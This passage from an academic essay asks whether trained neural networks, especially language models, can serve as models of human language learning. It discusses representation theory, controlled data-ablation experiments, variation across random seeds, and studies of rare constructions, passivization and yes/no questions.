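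Räz and Beisbart have the better argument about explanation. Someone who discovers that a network relies on snow to identify wolves has learned something about both the network and its link to wolves. Similarly, the scores of Lake and Baroni's network looked like good evidence for a link to people until other researchers probed the network and found rules it could not combine.

### Five things to establish

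"Evidence for the link" covers several different things. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022), in *Scientific Representation: An Inferentialist-Expressivist Manifesto*, divide the justification of a surrogative inference into five parts, which they call entitlements. A scientific community has to secure all five. Their main example is a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra arrived at independently:

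dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

As pure mathematics, the equations describe how fast two quantities, x and y, change. The quantities usually rise and fall in turn, but they stay constant if x = γ/δ and y = α/β. Lotka and Volterra took x to be the number of prey and y the number of predators. On that reading, α is the rate at which the prey multiply, βxy is the number that predators eat, δxy is the growth in predators from eating them, and γ is the rate at which predators die or leave. If α is 0.6, β is 0.02, δ is 0.001 and γ is 0.4, populations of 400 prey and 30 predators stay constant, because in each unit of time the prey gain and lose 240 animals and the predators gain and lose 12.

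Suppose ecologists want to draw conclusions from this about the lynx and their prey in nineteenth-century Canada. They need:

- Relevance: the model can answer the question they are asking, in spite of its simplifications.
- Characterisation: their reading of the symbols is scientifically defensible. Ecologists argued over αx, for instance, because it lets the prey multiply without limit when there are no predators.
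- Measurement: they have a sound way to put numbers on the symbols, if the answer depends on numbers. In this case they used the Hudson's Bay Company's records of pelts.
- Derivation: the result really does follow from the model.
- No defeaters: no other fact overturns the conclusion, such as a disease that is killing the lynx.

On this account, a model represents a target if and only if it has justified consequences that answer questions about the target. This is much stricter than Contessa's theory, under which Rutherford's model of the atom can represent a hockey puck.

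Kieval applies the list to what he calls generic networks, off-the-shelf architectures that researchers apply to a scientific problem with little regard for their knowledge of the problem. Choices about data and architecture can secure relevance, the selection of samples and input variables can secure measurement, and the network's calculation provides derivation. But characterisation is missing, because researchers have no agreed way of interpreting the network's parts as features of the target. If all five entitlements are necessary, generic networks don't support justified surrogative inference.

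One could fall back on Suárez's more relaxed account, which counts any use of one thing to draw conclusions about another as representation. Kieval thinks this makes the idea almost trivial, and suggests that researchers can instead supply characterisation indirectly, by building what they know about the target into the architecture. The main example is AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its designers built in geometric constraints, including the triangle inequality. If one amino acid is 4 units from a second, and the second is 5 units from a third, the first and third can be at most 9 units apart. Nobody knows what most of AlphaFold2's weights mean, but its designers have some reason to expect that what it learned reflects the real structure of proteins, because they ruled out some of the ways it could have gone wrong.

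Kieval admits that this is not full characterisation and that the reason it provides can be overturned. That reason supports trusting the network's answers more than it supports interpreting the network's parts. An AlphaFold2 user still can't point to a unit and infer something about a protein from it.

### When the target is a mind

In a footnote, Kieval sets aside networks that researchers use to model cognitive capacities, treating them as a special case with considerably different methods. In the same footnote, Kieval mentions research that matched successive layers of image-recognition networks with successive stages of visual processing in the primate brain. Boge also allows that a network can be a crude model of a brain and its training an abstract model of human learning. The sceptical argument is instead about networks that predict things like particle collisions.

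Researchers can pair more features of a trained network with a mind than with a protein, because people learn from examples and make mistakes, and proteins don't. They can pair the network's training data with a person's experience, and its errors with the person's errors. For vision, they can also try to pair the network's layers with stages of visual processing. These pairings may be wrong, but they are the kind of proposals that characterisation requires.

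Kieval's complaint about activation patching is also much weaker for models of cognition. Someone studying proteins may gain little from learning how a network does its calculations, but someone studying how people understand sentences has more reason to find out, because people might use the same method. The network's method could easily differ from theirs, just as either staircase network would be a wrong account of the wiring, so the researcher still needs evidence from people.

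Indirect characterisation, however, becomes harder. AlphaFold2's designers used the triangle inequality, which nobody doubted, but cognitive scientists disagree about what is built into a child, and that is often the question they want the network to help answer. In one study that Millière describes, McCoy and Griffiths gave a network the inductive biases of a hand-specified statistical model, meaning its preferences for some generalisations over others that fit the same data. After training on speech to children, the network outperformed standard ones on tests of English syntax. The design is theoretically motivated, and the result shows that the biases help a network, but it doesn't show whether children have them.

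The language models in most experiments are closer to Kieval's generic networks, since engineers designed the transformer to process text, not to resemble a child. The linguist Marco Baroni has suggested that an untrained network, taken as a whole, is equivalent to a theory about which grammars are possible, and that training turns it into one particular grammar. He adds that researchers must then have linguistic reasons for their choice of architecture, a requirement close to Kieval's.

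### What the learner hears

Millière makes a more direct case that networks can support surrogative reasoning about people, using the example of how children acquire language. Many linguists, following Noam Chomsky, argue that the speech children hear contains too little evidence to fix the grammar they end up with, so some knowledge of grammar must be innate. This argument from the poverty of the stimulus is difficult to test on children because researchers can hardly control or even record everything a child hears. They can, however, control all the text a network is trained on.

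Warstadt and Bowman, whose proposal Millière discusses, suggest removing a particular kind of evidence from the training text and testing whether the network learns without it. For example, a researcher could delete every sentence with three clauses nested inside one another, such as "The mice that the cat that the dog that the boy owns chases likes are asleep," train a network on the rest, and test whether it still prefers "the boy owns" to "the boy own" at that depth. If it does, at least one learner can acquire the pattern without seeing an example of it. Millière calls the use of networks as model learners surrogative reasoning, because researchers study the networks to draw conclusions about what matters in human language acquisition.

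The proposal holds up well against the sceptical argument. The researcher manipulates the set of sentences that the learner receives, which clearly corresponds to the sentences a child hears. The researcher then measures a preference between two verb forms, and people have such preferences too. Neither comparison requires knowing what a single weight stands for. The researcher also does more than read off a prediction, changing one thing to see what difference it makes, much as a shipbuilder can tow a hull at several speeds.

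The model in such an experiment is the learner together with its input. A sceptic might object that the training text is not part of the network, but it is part of the model, just as the water in the towing tank is part of what makes the model ship informative. The experiment therefore satisfies the premise that people must interpret parts of a model, because they interpret the text and the test. It does not challenge the premise that weights and units have no interpretation. But the sceptical conclusion follows only if the weights and units are the parts that need interpreting, and they aren't when the question is what a learner can get from a given input. Boge's concession that a network's function as a whole may represent something lends some support to this reply.

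A network's training data can stand for the language a child hears, but the two are hard to match. It is difficult to measure how much speech infants hear, and estimates range from one to 3,300 hours a year. The largest language models learn from far more words than a child does, though researchers can train smaller ones on realistic amounts. Children also hear speech from people who respond to them, in a world they can see and touch, while most language models get only text, which may include encyclopaedia articles and computer code.

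Millière argues that some of these differences don't matter. If a network learns a pattern without being able to see or touch anything, then children, who can do both, should be able to learn it too. A failure is much less informative, because the network may have needed sight or touch to learn the pattern.

This reasoning works only where the child has the advantage, and the network can have advantages too. Its text is already divided into tokens, for example, while an infant has to find the words in a stream of sound. Networks aren't blank slates either, as Millière points out, and different architectures can generalise differently from the same data, so a network may succeed because of a bias that children lack. To apply a result to children, a researcher has to say what in the child corresponds to the untrained network, which is much less obvious than what corresponds to the text. Researchers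 also have no rule like Froude's for converting one learner's results into another's.

Millière accordingly considers the case strongest for acquisition, where researchers can control the learner's input and base it on what they know about children. He finds it more controversial for adult competence, the knowledge of language that underlies what people say. For instance, a network trained on English may correctly produce "It's raining", but linguists also want to know why English needs "it" there when the word doesn't refer to anything. They have proposed a general principle that every clause must have a subject. Anyone looking for a rival explanation inside the network would have to work out what its weights and units do, and would still have to answer the sceptic's second premise.

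## What makes an experiment on a network controlled

In a controlled experiment, the researcher changes one factor, keeps the others that might matter the same, and compares the outcome with what happens without the change. Deleting every triply nested sentence from a network's training text, as Warstadt and Bowman propose, also reduces the amount of text. If the network then fails a later test, either change could be responsible.

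### What researchers can change

A network's training data are often the easiest thing to change. People see horizontal and vertical lines more sharply than slanted ones, and Taylor and Taylor (2020), in *Artificial cognition*, describe a study in which Henderson and Serences found a similar bias in a network trained to classify photographs. Henderson and Serences compared the network with an untrained copy that had random weights, to check whether the architecture alone produced the bias. They then retrained the network on rotated photographs, and its preferred orientations rotated to match, so the bias came from the photographs.

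Geirhos and colleagues changed the test input by making pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly called this a cat, while the networks tended to classify it as an elephant. Networks retrained on pictures with altered textures relied more on shape, so the usual training photographs, and not just the architecture, contributed to the preference for texture.

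Researchers can also change the training objective. In *How cognitive science can contribute to AI*, the cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen describes networks that could hardly learn certain tasks from rewards alone, but learned them once they also had to predict verbal explanations. To check whether any extra language would have helped, his team tried statements that were true but irrelevant to the situation, and these brought no such benefit.

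Taylor and Taylor's example of a change in architecture concerns visual crowding, the difficulty people have in recognising an object with others close around it. Standard image networks have this difficulty too. A network that processed the centre of an image differently from its edges, somewhat as the eye does, could cope with clutter around a central object, but only if it did not pool information from across the image until its last stage. Finally, a researcher can change a network's internal state after training, for example by setting some weights to zero, and use the unchanged copy as the control.

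Much of this is possible because a network is stored as a file that can be copied exactly. A researcher can start two training runs from identical weights, or give a hundred tests to a hundred identical copies. As long as the weights stay frozen, a network doesn't get tired or learn from the test, and it gives the same response to the same input every time unless its makers built in randomness.

### Children, patients and animals

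Psychologists can't ethically keep a child from hearing relative clauses for five years. They can add to a child's experience, with extra lessons or invented words, but to study the effects of hearing less they have to find children who already hear less. Those children may also differ in family income, health or schooling, any of which could affect their language.

Studies of patients with brain damage have a similar problem. A stroke may destroy several regions at once, and researchers seldom have test results from before the stroke. Drugs, magnetic stimulation and medically necessary surgery allow intervention in human brains only within narrow limits. Taylor and Taylor found no limits on what a researcher may do to an algorithm, and in 2020 few ethics boards reviewed machine learning research.

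Ethics boards regulate animal research less strictly than human research, so biologists can remove brain tissue from a rat or control what it experiences from birth. But rats can't learn English, and Trott argues in *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?* that the lack of an animal model is one reason the mechanisms of language are hard to study. Researchers must infer them from behaviour, or from scans that record changes in blood oxygen across whole brain regions, too coarsely to show what individual neurons do.

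### Networks as laboratory animals

The idea that networks could fill this gap is older than language models. McCloskey (1991) argued in *Networks and Theories* that connectionist networks are neither theories of cognition nor simulations of theories, but can still help researchers develop theories. According to Green (2001) in *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, McCloskey thought of networks as models in the way that animals are models of people. Researchers can do things to a network that they can't do to a person, and then generalise from the results. They also know the network's structure exactly, which they will never know for a brain.

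On this view, it matters less that nobody can find a theory by inspecting a network's weights. Researchers can experiment on the network and write the theory themselves, as psychologists do when they study learning in rats.

Green rejected the analogy for two reasons. The first is that rats and people share much of their physiology and evolutionary history, so psychologists can reasonably expect the same laws of conditioning to hold for both. Networks share no such history with people, so nothing justifies a similar assumption about them at the outset.

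Green's other reason is that running a network isn't empirical research. A network is a formal system, so its program and inputs determine its output, just as the numbers in a sum determine the answer. The output could not have been different, even if the researcher had to run the network to learn what it was.

This second objection proves less than Green wanted. Ecologists also derive what happens to lynx from the Lotka–Volterra equations, and they still learn from the derivation once they have justified their reading of the symbols. A training run with a fixed seed has only one possible result, but nobody can work out that result without doing the run. A researcher who wants to know what a training recipe usually produces has to sample runs and estimate, much as they would sample rats.

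The first objection is much harder to answer. Shared ancestry gives a biologist some reason to trust even an unchecked comparison between species, whereas each comparison between a network and a person needs its own evidence. That need is greatest when the comparison is about learning. The 2019 review *Harnessing behavioral diversity to understand circuits for cognition* calls networks "artificial model organisms" and welcomes the chance to train thousands of them. It accepts them as models of an animal's behaviour at a given moment, but considers them highly problematic as models of how animals learn. This concern applies to experiments that change a network's training data, because they are mostly about learning.

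Some researchers now try to build in the missing similarity. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, concedes that current AI models were not designed to explain the brain. One remedy is brain-tuning, in which researchers adjust a trained language model so that its internal activity better matches brain recordings from people doing a natural task. Because the researchers put this similarity there, finding it afterwards is not evidence that networks and brains arrive at the same solution independently.

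### Finding data and making data

The choice of training data can make an experiment on a network uncontrolled, whatever the network can stand for. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether networks learn a construction better when they see more examples of it. They could train networks on different existing texts and compare those whose texts happen to contain few examples with those whose texts contain many. Or they could set the number of examples themselves.

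Statisticians distinguish the two with a notation associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of an outcome Y among the cases in which X happens to have the value x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x and leaves everything else to follow as it normally would. If Z stands for whatever normally determines X, then:

P(Y | X = x) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z | X = x)

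P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

The sums run over all values of Z and differ only in the last term. Selecting cases by their value of X also changes the distribution of Z, while setting X does not.

Suppose half of a set of languages are simple and half are complex. In both kinds, more examples of a construction reduce a network's error, but 90% of texts in simple languages contain few examples, compared with 10% of texts in complex ones.

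| Error rate (invented) | Few examples | Many examples |
|---|---|---|
| Simple languages | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Complex languages | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average over texts as found | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Average when the researcher sets the number | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The texts with few examples are mostly in simple languages, so their average error is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.24. The texts with many examples are mostly in complex languages, so their average error is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.37. Someone who only compared the texts as found would conclude that examples increase error.

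*Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) reports a reversal like this in real networks. The researchers used probabilistic finite automata to generate their languages. Such an automaton moves between a fixed set of states with fixed probabilities and writes a symbol at each move, so the language's sentences are strings like *abba*. Because the researchers know the automaton, they know the correct probability of every next symbol and can measure how far a network's probabilities are from it.

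They generated 952 random automata with 50 states and 10 symbols each. When they left the number of times a symbol occurred to chance, the networks' error on that symbol rose with the number of occurrences up to about 250, then fell. When they set the number themselves, using 97 of the automata, error fell as the number grew. The automata that naturally produced few occurrences of a symbol were easier to learn.

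To control how many times a symbol occurs in a collection of strings, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues compute the probability of every possible count in advance. Generating collections until one has the right count soon becomes impractical as the desired count moves away from the usual one. Suppose a string contains the symbol once with probability 0.3 and otherwise not at all. Two strings then contain it zero times in total with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, once with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, and twice with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. To get exactly one occurrence, the program chooses which string will have it, with equal chances, and then generates each string to fit. The same method works for hundreds of strings and for symbols that can occur many times in each.

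Mixing easy and hard automata did not fully explain the reversal. In another experiment, the researchers used a single arrangement of 40 states and varied only the probabilities of the moves. The two methods still disagreed at most of the states examined. When occurrences were few, they sometimes differed by a factor of about ten.

Even when the researcher sets a number, changing it may change other things too. For instance, a string with more *b*s may also be longer. A program can count the *b*s exactly, but finding every instance of an English construction requires a parser or an annotator, and either will miss some.

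### Removing a construction

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much relative clauses, such as "that the boys own", help a network to learn agreement between subjects and verbs. The test is whether the network gives a higher probability to "the dog that the boys own is asleep" than to the same sentence with "are". A network that guessed would score 0.50. The researcher trains ten networks on each of three texts, with these invented results:

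| Training text | Mean accuracy over ten seeds (invented) |
|---|---|
| Full text | 0.80 |
| Sentences with relative clauses removed | 0.72 |
| Same amount of unrelated text removed | 0.79 |

Compared with the full text, removing relative clauses costs 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08. But these networks also had less text to learn from. The third group shows that losing this much text costs 0.80 − 0.79 = 0.01 by itself. The remaining 0.07 is the effect of losing relative clauses in particular, and comparing the two reduced texts gives it directly:

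E[accuracy | do(remove unrelated text)] − E[accuracy | do(remove relative clauses)] = 0.79 − 0.72 = 0.07

E stands for the mean over training runs.

Engineers at NVIDIA used a control like this with PilotNet, a network that steers a car from camera images. They suspected it relied on contours at ground level. They shifted the pixels they thought mattered, all the other pixels, or the whole image. Shifting the pixels they thought mattered changed the steering about as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the other pixels changed it very little. If they hadn't tested the other pixels, they could not have ruled out that PilotNet responds to any disturbance of the image.

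The better the unrelated text matches what it replaces, the more one can trust the 0.07. Sentences with relative clauses tend to be long, so if the researcher removed mostly short sentences for the control, part of the 0.07 could come from losing long ones. The researcher should therefore match the two sets of deleted sentences for length, and preferably for vocabulary too. Networks trained without relative clauses still scored well above chance, presumably because they had learned something about agreement from other sentences. The result therefore doesn't mean that the networks need relative clauses.

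### Why one network isn't enough

The researcher in this example trained thirty networks. Training only one network on each text and testing it on many sentences would have taken less computation, and the result might have looked just as convincing. With 1,000 test sentences and accuracies of 0.79 and 0.72, the standard error of the difference is √(0.79 × 0.21/1,000 + 0.72 × 0.28/1,000), or about 0.019. The difference of 0.07 is nearly four times that.

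But this calculation only covers chance variation in which sentences were tested. Accuracy also varies with the random seed used in training. Suppose networks trained on the same text vary in accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.05. Two of them would then differ by 0.07 or more about a third of the time. Testing on 100,000 sentences would reduce the standard error from sentence sampling to 0.002, but it would not reduce the variation between seeds. With ten networks per text, the standard error of the difference due to seeds is 0.05 × √(2/10), or about 0.022, so a difference of 0.07 would be about three standard errors.

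Which units to count as independent depends on the claim. If the claim is about one particular network, such as one released by a company, the units are the test items. If it is about the effects of a kind of training, each training run is one unit, however many questions the researcher asks the resulting network. Similarly, a psychologist who tested one child on 1,000 sentences would have a sample of one child. If the claim is meant to cover both new runs and new sentences, variation across both matters, and Lampinen recommends mixed models, a statistical method that can handle them together.

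Networks with similar accuracy can differ internally. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Each classified between 84.4% and 85.9% of images correctly. They then gave each network the same 1,000 images and measured how differently a given layer responded to the two images in each of the 499,500 possible pairs. These measurements give each network a list of distances, and two networks' lists will agree if the same pairs produce similar responses in both.

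In the first layer the lists agreed closely. By the last layer they shared on average only 44% of their variance, a drop similar to that between networks trained on separate sets of images. The shared variance fell to 71% in a second architecture, and to 62% in one of the later layers of AlexNet, which neuroscientists have often compared with the brain. A researcher who compared a single network with a brain could therefore get a different answer by changing the seed.

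The networks differed mainly in how they represented individual images. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the responses to each category, the networks shared 88% of the variance in the same last layer. They placed cats relative to lorries in much the same way, but differed in how they placed pictures of cats relative to each other. One network may therefore be a fair guide to how the others arrange categories, but a poor guide to how they treat particular pictures.

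Language models also vary unevenly across seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to an existing family of models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes. Training mostly followed the same course whatever the seed, but a few runs were outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. These probabilities first became more alike during training and then diverged. They later converged again in larger models but not in smaller ones. The models agreed more on common words and function words, such as "the", than on rare words and content words. This is a problem for cognitive scientists, who often train small models and ask about rare constructions.

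Two studies from 2026 show why a single training run may not be enough to establish an experimental effect. Both tested pre-pretraining, in which a network learns from artificial strings, such as nested brackets, before it sees natural language. With three seeds, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found a steady gain of 1.7 to 1.9 points on general language tasks. On a test of grammar, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, while the networks without pre-pretraining differed from each other by 1.6 points. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) repeated identical set-ups three times. In some of them, one run showed a gain and another a loss, so a researcher who did only one run could have honestly reported either.

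Taylor and Taylor doubt that the usual statistics for generalising from a sample suit machines, because algorithms don't share a common design as human brains do. That is a good reason not to generalise from one architecture to another. But runs of the same training recipe do form a population, and ten runs with different random seeds are a sample of that population, not of neural networks in general, let alone learners in general.

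The best of several runs is good evidence of what a recipe can achieve, but weak evidence of what it normally produces. In one experiment, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues trained ten networks of each architecture per setting and kept only the most accurate, so that an unlucky run would not distort the comparison between architectures.

### Do artificial experiments mislead?

A well-controlled experiment with many seeds may still show only what happens in one artificial setting. Whether its result holds elsewhere is a question of external validity. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, argue that cognitive science relies too heavily on small, simplified tasks. In one of their examples, mice typically need 10,000 trials over three to six weeks to reach about 67% accuracy on a standard two-choice laboratory task. Mice that could freely explore a maze with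 63 junctions found the best route to a reward after getting it about ten times.

Simple tasks can also fail to separate rival theories. People's choices in a small learning task could come from reinforcement learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, or from simple associations combined with working memory. The two theories predict different choices only when people have to learn about a handful of objects at once instead of two or three.

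The setting in which a network is trained can change what it learns. Lampinen's post *What cognitive science can learn from AI* describes a study in which networks learned the same phrases in different surroundings and then had to understand new combinations of the words. Networks trained in an interactive three-dimensional world got every combination right, while those trained on still images did much worse. A researcher who used only the images might have attributed the poor results to the architecture.

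Lampinen also warns against "setting your own homework", where researchers think the mind works by logic, so they design a logic puzzle and show that a logical model solves it. Carvalho and Lampinen would keep simple experiments, but they also want researchers to manipulate the variable they care about within material that is otherwise rich and varied, and to check that one model can predict behaviour in both simple and natural settings.

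The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers disagreed in a comment on Lampinen's post. Bowers argued that people in experiments already have a lifetime of varied experience, and that researchers use artificial stimuli to find out what solution their brains have arrived at. If changing a stimulus affects people and a network differently, the network has probably found a different solution, however well it handles ordinary photographs. Bowers added that most researchers are trying to characterise particular properties of the visual system rather than model all of it. Bowers would also consider a model deficient if it worked only on artificial stimuli.

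The experiment using an image of a cat with an elephant's skin supports Bowers's view. Photographs of ordinary cats could not have revealed the difference between people and networks, because shape and texture go together in them. Lampinen cites the same experiment as a way of keeping control over natural images, so his and Bowers's views on testing are closer than they first appear.

Their arguments also apply to different stages of an experiment. Bowers defends artificial tests by arguing that the people taking them have had rich experience. A network trained only on a toy task has had none, so this defence doesn't cover artificial training, where Lampinen's evidence is strongest. The relative-clause experiment meets both standards fairly well, because its networks learn from ordinary text with one construction missing and its test sentences are artificial pairs that differ in a single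 verb.

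## Experiments that change what a network learns from

The relative-clause experiment used invented figures, but researchers have run real ones on the same plan.

### A beautiful five days

English speakers accept "a beautiful five days in Texas", although "a" normally goes with a singular noun and "a five days" is wrong. The pattern is rare, so people must learn it from few examples. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) tested whether a learner could work it out from more common patterns such as "a few days".

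They used the 100-million-word corpus of BabyLM, a series of challenges in which researchers train language models on roughly as much language as a person encounters. They found the construction 2,448 times, in about 0.02% of the utterances, and replaced those utterances with repeats of others from the corpus so that every network was trained on the same number of tokens. They trained three transformers on each version of the corpus, each with a different seed.

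The test had 2,027 phrases that people had rated clearly acceptable and that did not appear in the training text. Each phrase competed with four corrupted versions. For "a beautiful five days", these would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". A network got the item right only if it scored the real phrase above all four, so guessing would succeed (1/2)⁴ = 6.25% of the time. The score was

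(1/n) × log [p(phrase | preceding words) / p_u(phrase)]

where n is the phrase's length in tokens, p is the network's probability and p_u is the probability based on word frequencies alone. Suppose a network gives a four-token phrase a probability of one in 10⁸, and the frequencies alone give one in 10¹⁴. The ratio is 10⁶, and the score is 13.8/4, or about 3.5. Dividing by p_u stops a phrase from winning just because its words are common.

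Networks trained on the full text got about 70% right. Networks trained on text with no detected examples still got 47%. The search might have missed a few examples, so Misra and Mahowald checked whether a few could matter. They replaced 300 of the real phrases with a scrambled version and left the others in the text. This hardly changed the networks' scores on either the real or the scrambled pattern, so a few hundred missed examples are unlikely to explain the 47%. In another control, they put all the real phrases in the order "five beautiful a days". The resulting networks scored 37% on that order and 43% on the real one, which they hadn't seen, so something else in the text must have favoured the real pattern.

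To find out which other phrases help a network learn the construction, the researchers removed one type of phrase at a time from the training text, along with the construction itself. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" didn't matter, although they differ by only one word from the target, "a beautiful five days". Removing phrases that treat a plural quantity as a single thing, such as "a few days" or "six months is a long time", made the unseen construction 36.5% less likely on average. Removing a much larger random selection of text had a smaller effect.

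The scores also depended on a less interesting cue, how often adjectives follow "a" and "an". In this corpus, these words come before an adjective about 14.6 times as often as before a numeral, which by itself favours "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days". When Misra and Mahowald evened out these frequencies, the network's scores fell sharply. The scores of a simple model that only counts sequences of up to four words also fell. That model got 0% on the main test, so counting short sequences can't explain the whole result, but it may explain part of it. The experiment shows that a learner without built-in grammar can acquire much of a rare construction from its more common relatives. It doesn't establish how much of this learning concerns quantities rather than what usually follows "a".

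### Verbs that resist the passive

Learners also have to discover exceptions. Most English verbs that take an object can be used in the passive, but "One hour was lasted by the meeting" is wrong. Speakers can't be rejecting it merely because they have never heard it, since they accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer", which they have probably never heard either.

Linguists have proposed two kinds of evidence that learners might use to work out that a verb like "last" can't be passivized. According to the entrenchment hypothesis, a learner who often hears a verb in the active but hardly ever in the passive concludes that the passive is wrong. According to the affectedness hypothesis, the learner relies on meaning, because the passive suits verbs that describe something happening to the object. In "The meeting lasted an hour," the meeting doesn't do anything to the hour. The two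 kinds of evidence overlap in ordinary English, where verbs like "last" are both rare in the passive and low in affectedness. Leong and Linzen (2024) separated them in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* by editing the models' training text.

They first asked English speakers to rate active and passive sentences on a slider from 0 to 100. The passive drop (the active rating minus the passive one) averaged 8.9 points for verbs like "hit" and 61.9 for "last", "require" and "take". They then trained GPT-2 small, a transformer with 117 million parameters, on 100 million words of web text five times, each with a different random seed, and calculated a similar drop from the sentences' log-probabilities. Across 28 verbs, the networks' drops correlated with people's at 0.91. On another team's set of 475 verbs, for which the human ratings were less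 reliable, the correlation was only 0.42.

To test entrenchment, they deleted sentences until an ordinary verb was as rare in the passive, relative to the active, as a resistant one:

| Verb and text | Active sentences | Passive sentences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "last", original | 723 | 4 | 181 |
| "drop", original | 3,279 | 1,146 | 2.9 |
| "drop", altered | 3,253 | 18 | 181 |

In all 12 pairs of verbs tested, the altered verb's passive drop grew by two to four units of log-probability, while the other verbs showed no significant change. But the altered verbs generally remained more acceptable in the passive than the verbs they were altered to match, so the networks can't be relying on frequency alone.

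To test the role of affectedness, Leong and Linzen replaced ordinary verbs in active sentences with verbs that resist the passive. In one resulting text, a pilot "lasted" a bomb into the water. They removed an equal number of each verb's original active sentences to keep its frequency the same. "Cost" and "resemble" became more acceptable in the passive, but "last" did not consistently become so. This may be because only 13% of the uses of "last" were active sentences with an object, and the swap did not change other uses, such as "expect it to last."

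Leong and Linzen's final experiment added an invented verb to the training data, always in the active, in up to 2,000 sentences. The more often the verb appeared, the lower the networks' acceptability scores for its passive, as entrenchment predicts. Affectedness predicts that the passive should be more acceptable if the verb appeared in sentences where something happens to the object. The result went slightly the other way (p = 0.049), although Leong and Linzen count it as support for the hypothesis. The comparison is also harder to interpret because the two conditions used different test sentences. Two experiments therefore support entrenchment, but only one supports affectedness, and it worked consistently for two verbs out of three.

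These results show that a learner could acquire exceptions by tracking frequencies, but they are weaker evidence that children do. Leong and Linzen point out that a network trained to predict words is unsurprisingly sensitive to how often words occur together, while people, who use sentences to communicate, may give more weight to meaning.

### Fifteen constructions removed in turn

A researcher who studies only one construction may happen to pick an easy one. In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) made 15 filtered versions of an 83-million-token Wikipedia corpus. One filter removed every sentence whose subject contained a prepositional phrase, as in "a sketch of lights". Networks trained on the remaining text then had to choose between "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" and the same sentence with "don't". They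 could still get this right if they had learned that a verb agrees with the main noun of its subject, and had seen phrases like "of lights" attached to nouns outside the subject.

This filter discarded 18.5% of the sentences and others as little as 0.01%, so the researchers cut each filtered version and the full text to 2.4 million sentences. The number of tokens still varied by about 4% because some filters removed mostly long sentences. The researchers trained five transformers and five LSTMs on each of the 16 texts. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a running memory. The transformers and LSTMs had nearly the same number of parameters.

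Filtering generally did little harm to the networks' judgments. The transformers predicted text better but were no better at generalising to what the filters had removed. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), a thesis that includes this study, concludes that memorisation alone can't explain how well language models do on grammar tests.

That conclusion is sound, but the kind of indirect evidence left to the networks varied greatly between filters. Some filters removed a whole type of structure, while others removed it only for the words in the test. The passive filter, for example, deleted passives of the tested verbs and left all other passives in place, so the networks only had to extend a familiar pattern to a new verb. For the filter on phrases such as "at most six lakes", Patil and colleagues could not readily identify what remaining evidence a network might use. A network that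 succeeds there may have learned a general rule or found a shortcut in the test sentences.

### What children hear and see

Sentences average 25 words in Wikipedia but only five in recorded speech to American children. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) therefore used a collection of 9.6 million words spoken to children, training networks on nine-tenths of it and holding back the rest for checking and testing. They tested the networks on the rule for forming yes/no questions, a classic example in the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

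To turn "The boy who has talked can read" into a question, English speakers move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front and say "Can the boy who has talked read?" This rule depends on the sentence's hierarchical structure. A simpler rule would move the first auxiliary and give "Has the boy who talked can read?" Nearly all the questions that children hear fit both rules, but children reliably favour the hierarchical one.

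Yedetore and colleagues trained ten LSTMs and ten transformers, then tested each network on six versions of a question. The versions were made by moving either the first or the main auxiliary and deleting the first, the main or neither from its original place. Two of the six followed a fully hierarchical rule. The LSTMs chose one of these two 26% of the time and the transformers 27%, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. The networks most often chose questions like "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which move the first auxiliary but delete the main one.

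In a second experiment, they trained networks to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 pairs from the same speech. On ordinary sentences, the networks almost always began the question with the right word. When the two rules gave different questions, the networks followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one, and sometimes favoured a particular auxiliary wherever it stood. Training the networks first on all the other speech did not consistently improve their results.

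Yedetore and colleagues think this supports the view that children have a built-in bias towards hierarchical rules. But the networks were trained on only about 8.5 million words, while American children have heard roughly 10 to 33 million by the age of three. The networks also had no intonation, surroundings or conversation to learn from, any of which might help a child. Earlier networks trained on internet text had done well on yes/no questions, but they also differed in architecture, task and test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training text.

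Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, dealt with several of these problems. They assembled texts of 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three quarters transcribed speech, to match estimates of what children hear by age five. They made two versions of each text, equal in size, one without the sentences that directly settle certain grammatical questions and one with those sentences at their natural rate. These sentences made up about 0.2% of the original texts for yes/no questions and 0.07% for binding, the rule by which "herself" in "The boy said the girl likes herself" must refer to the girl.

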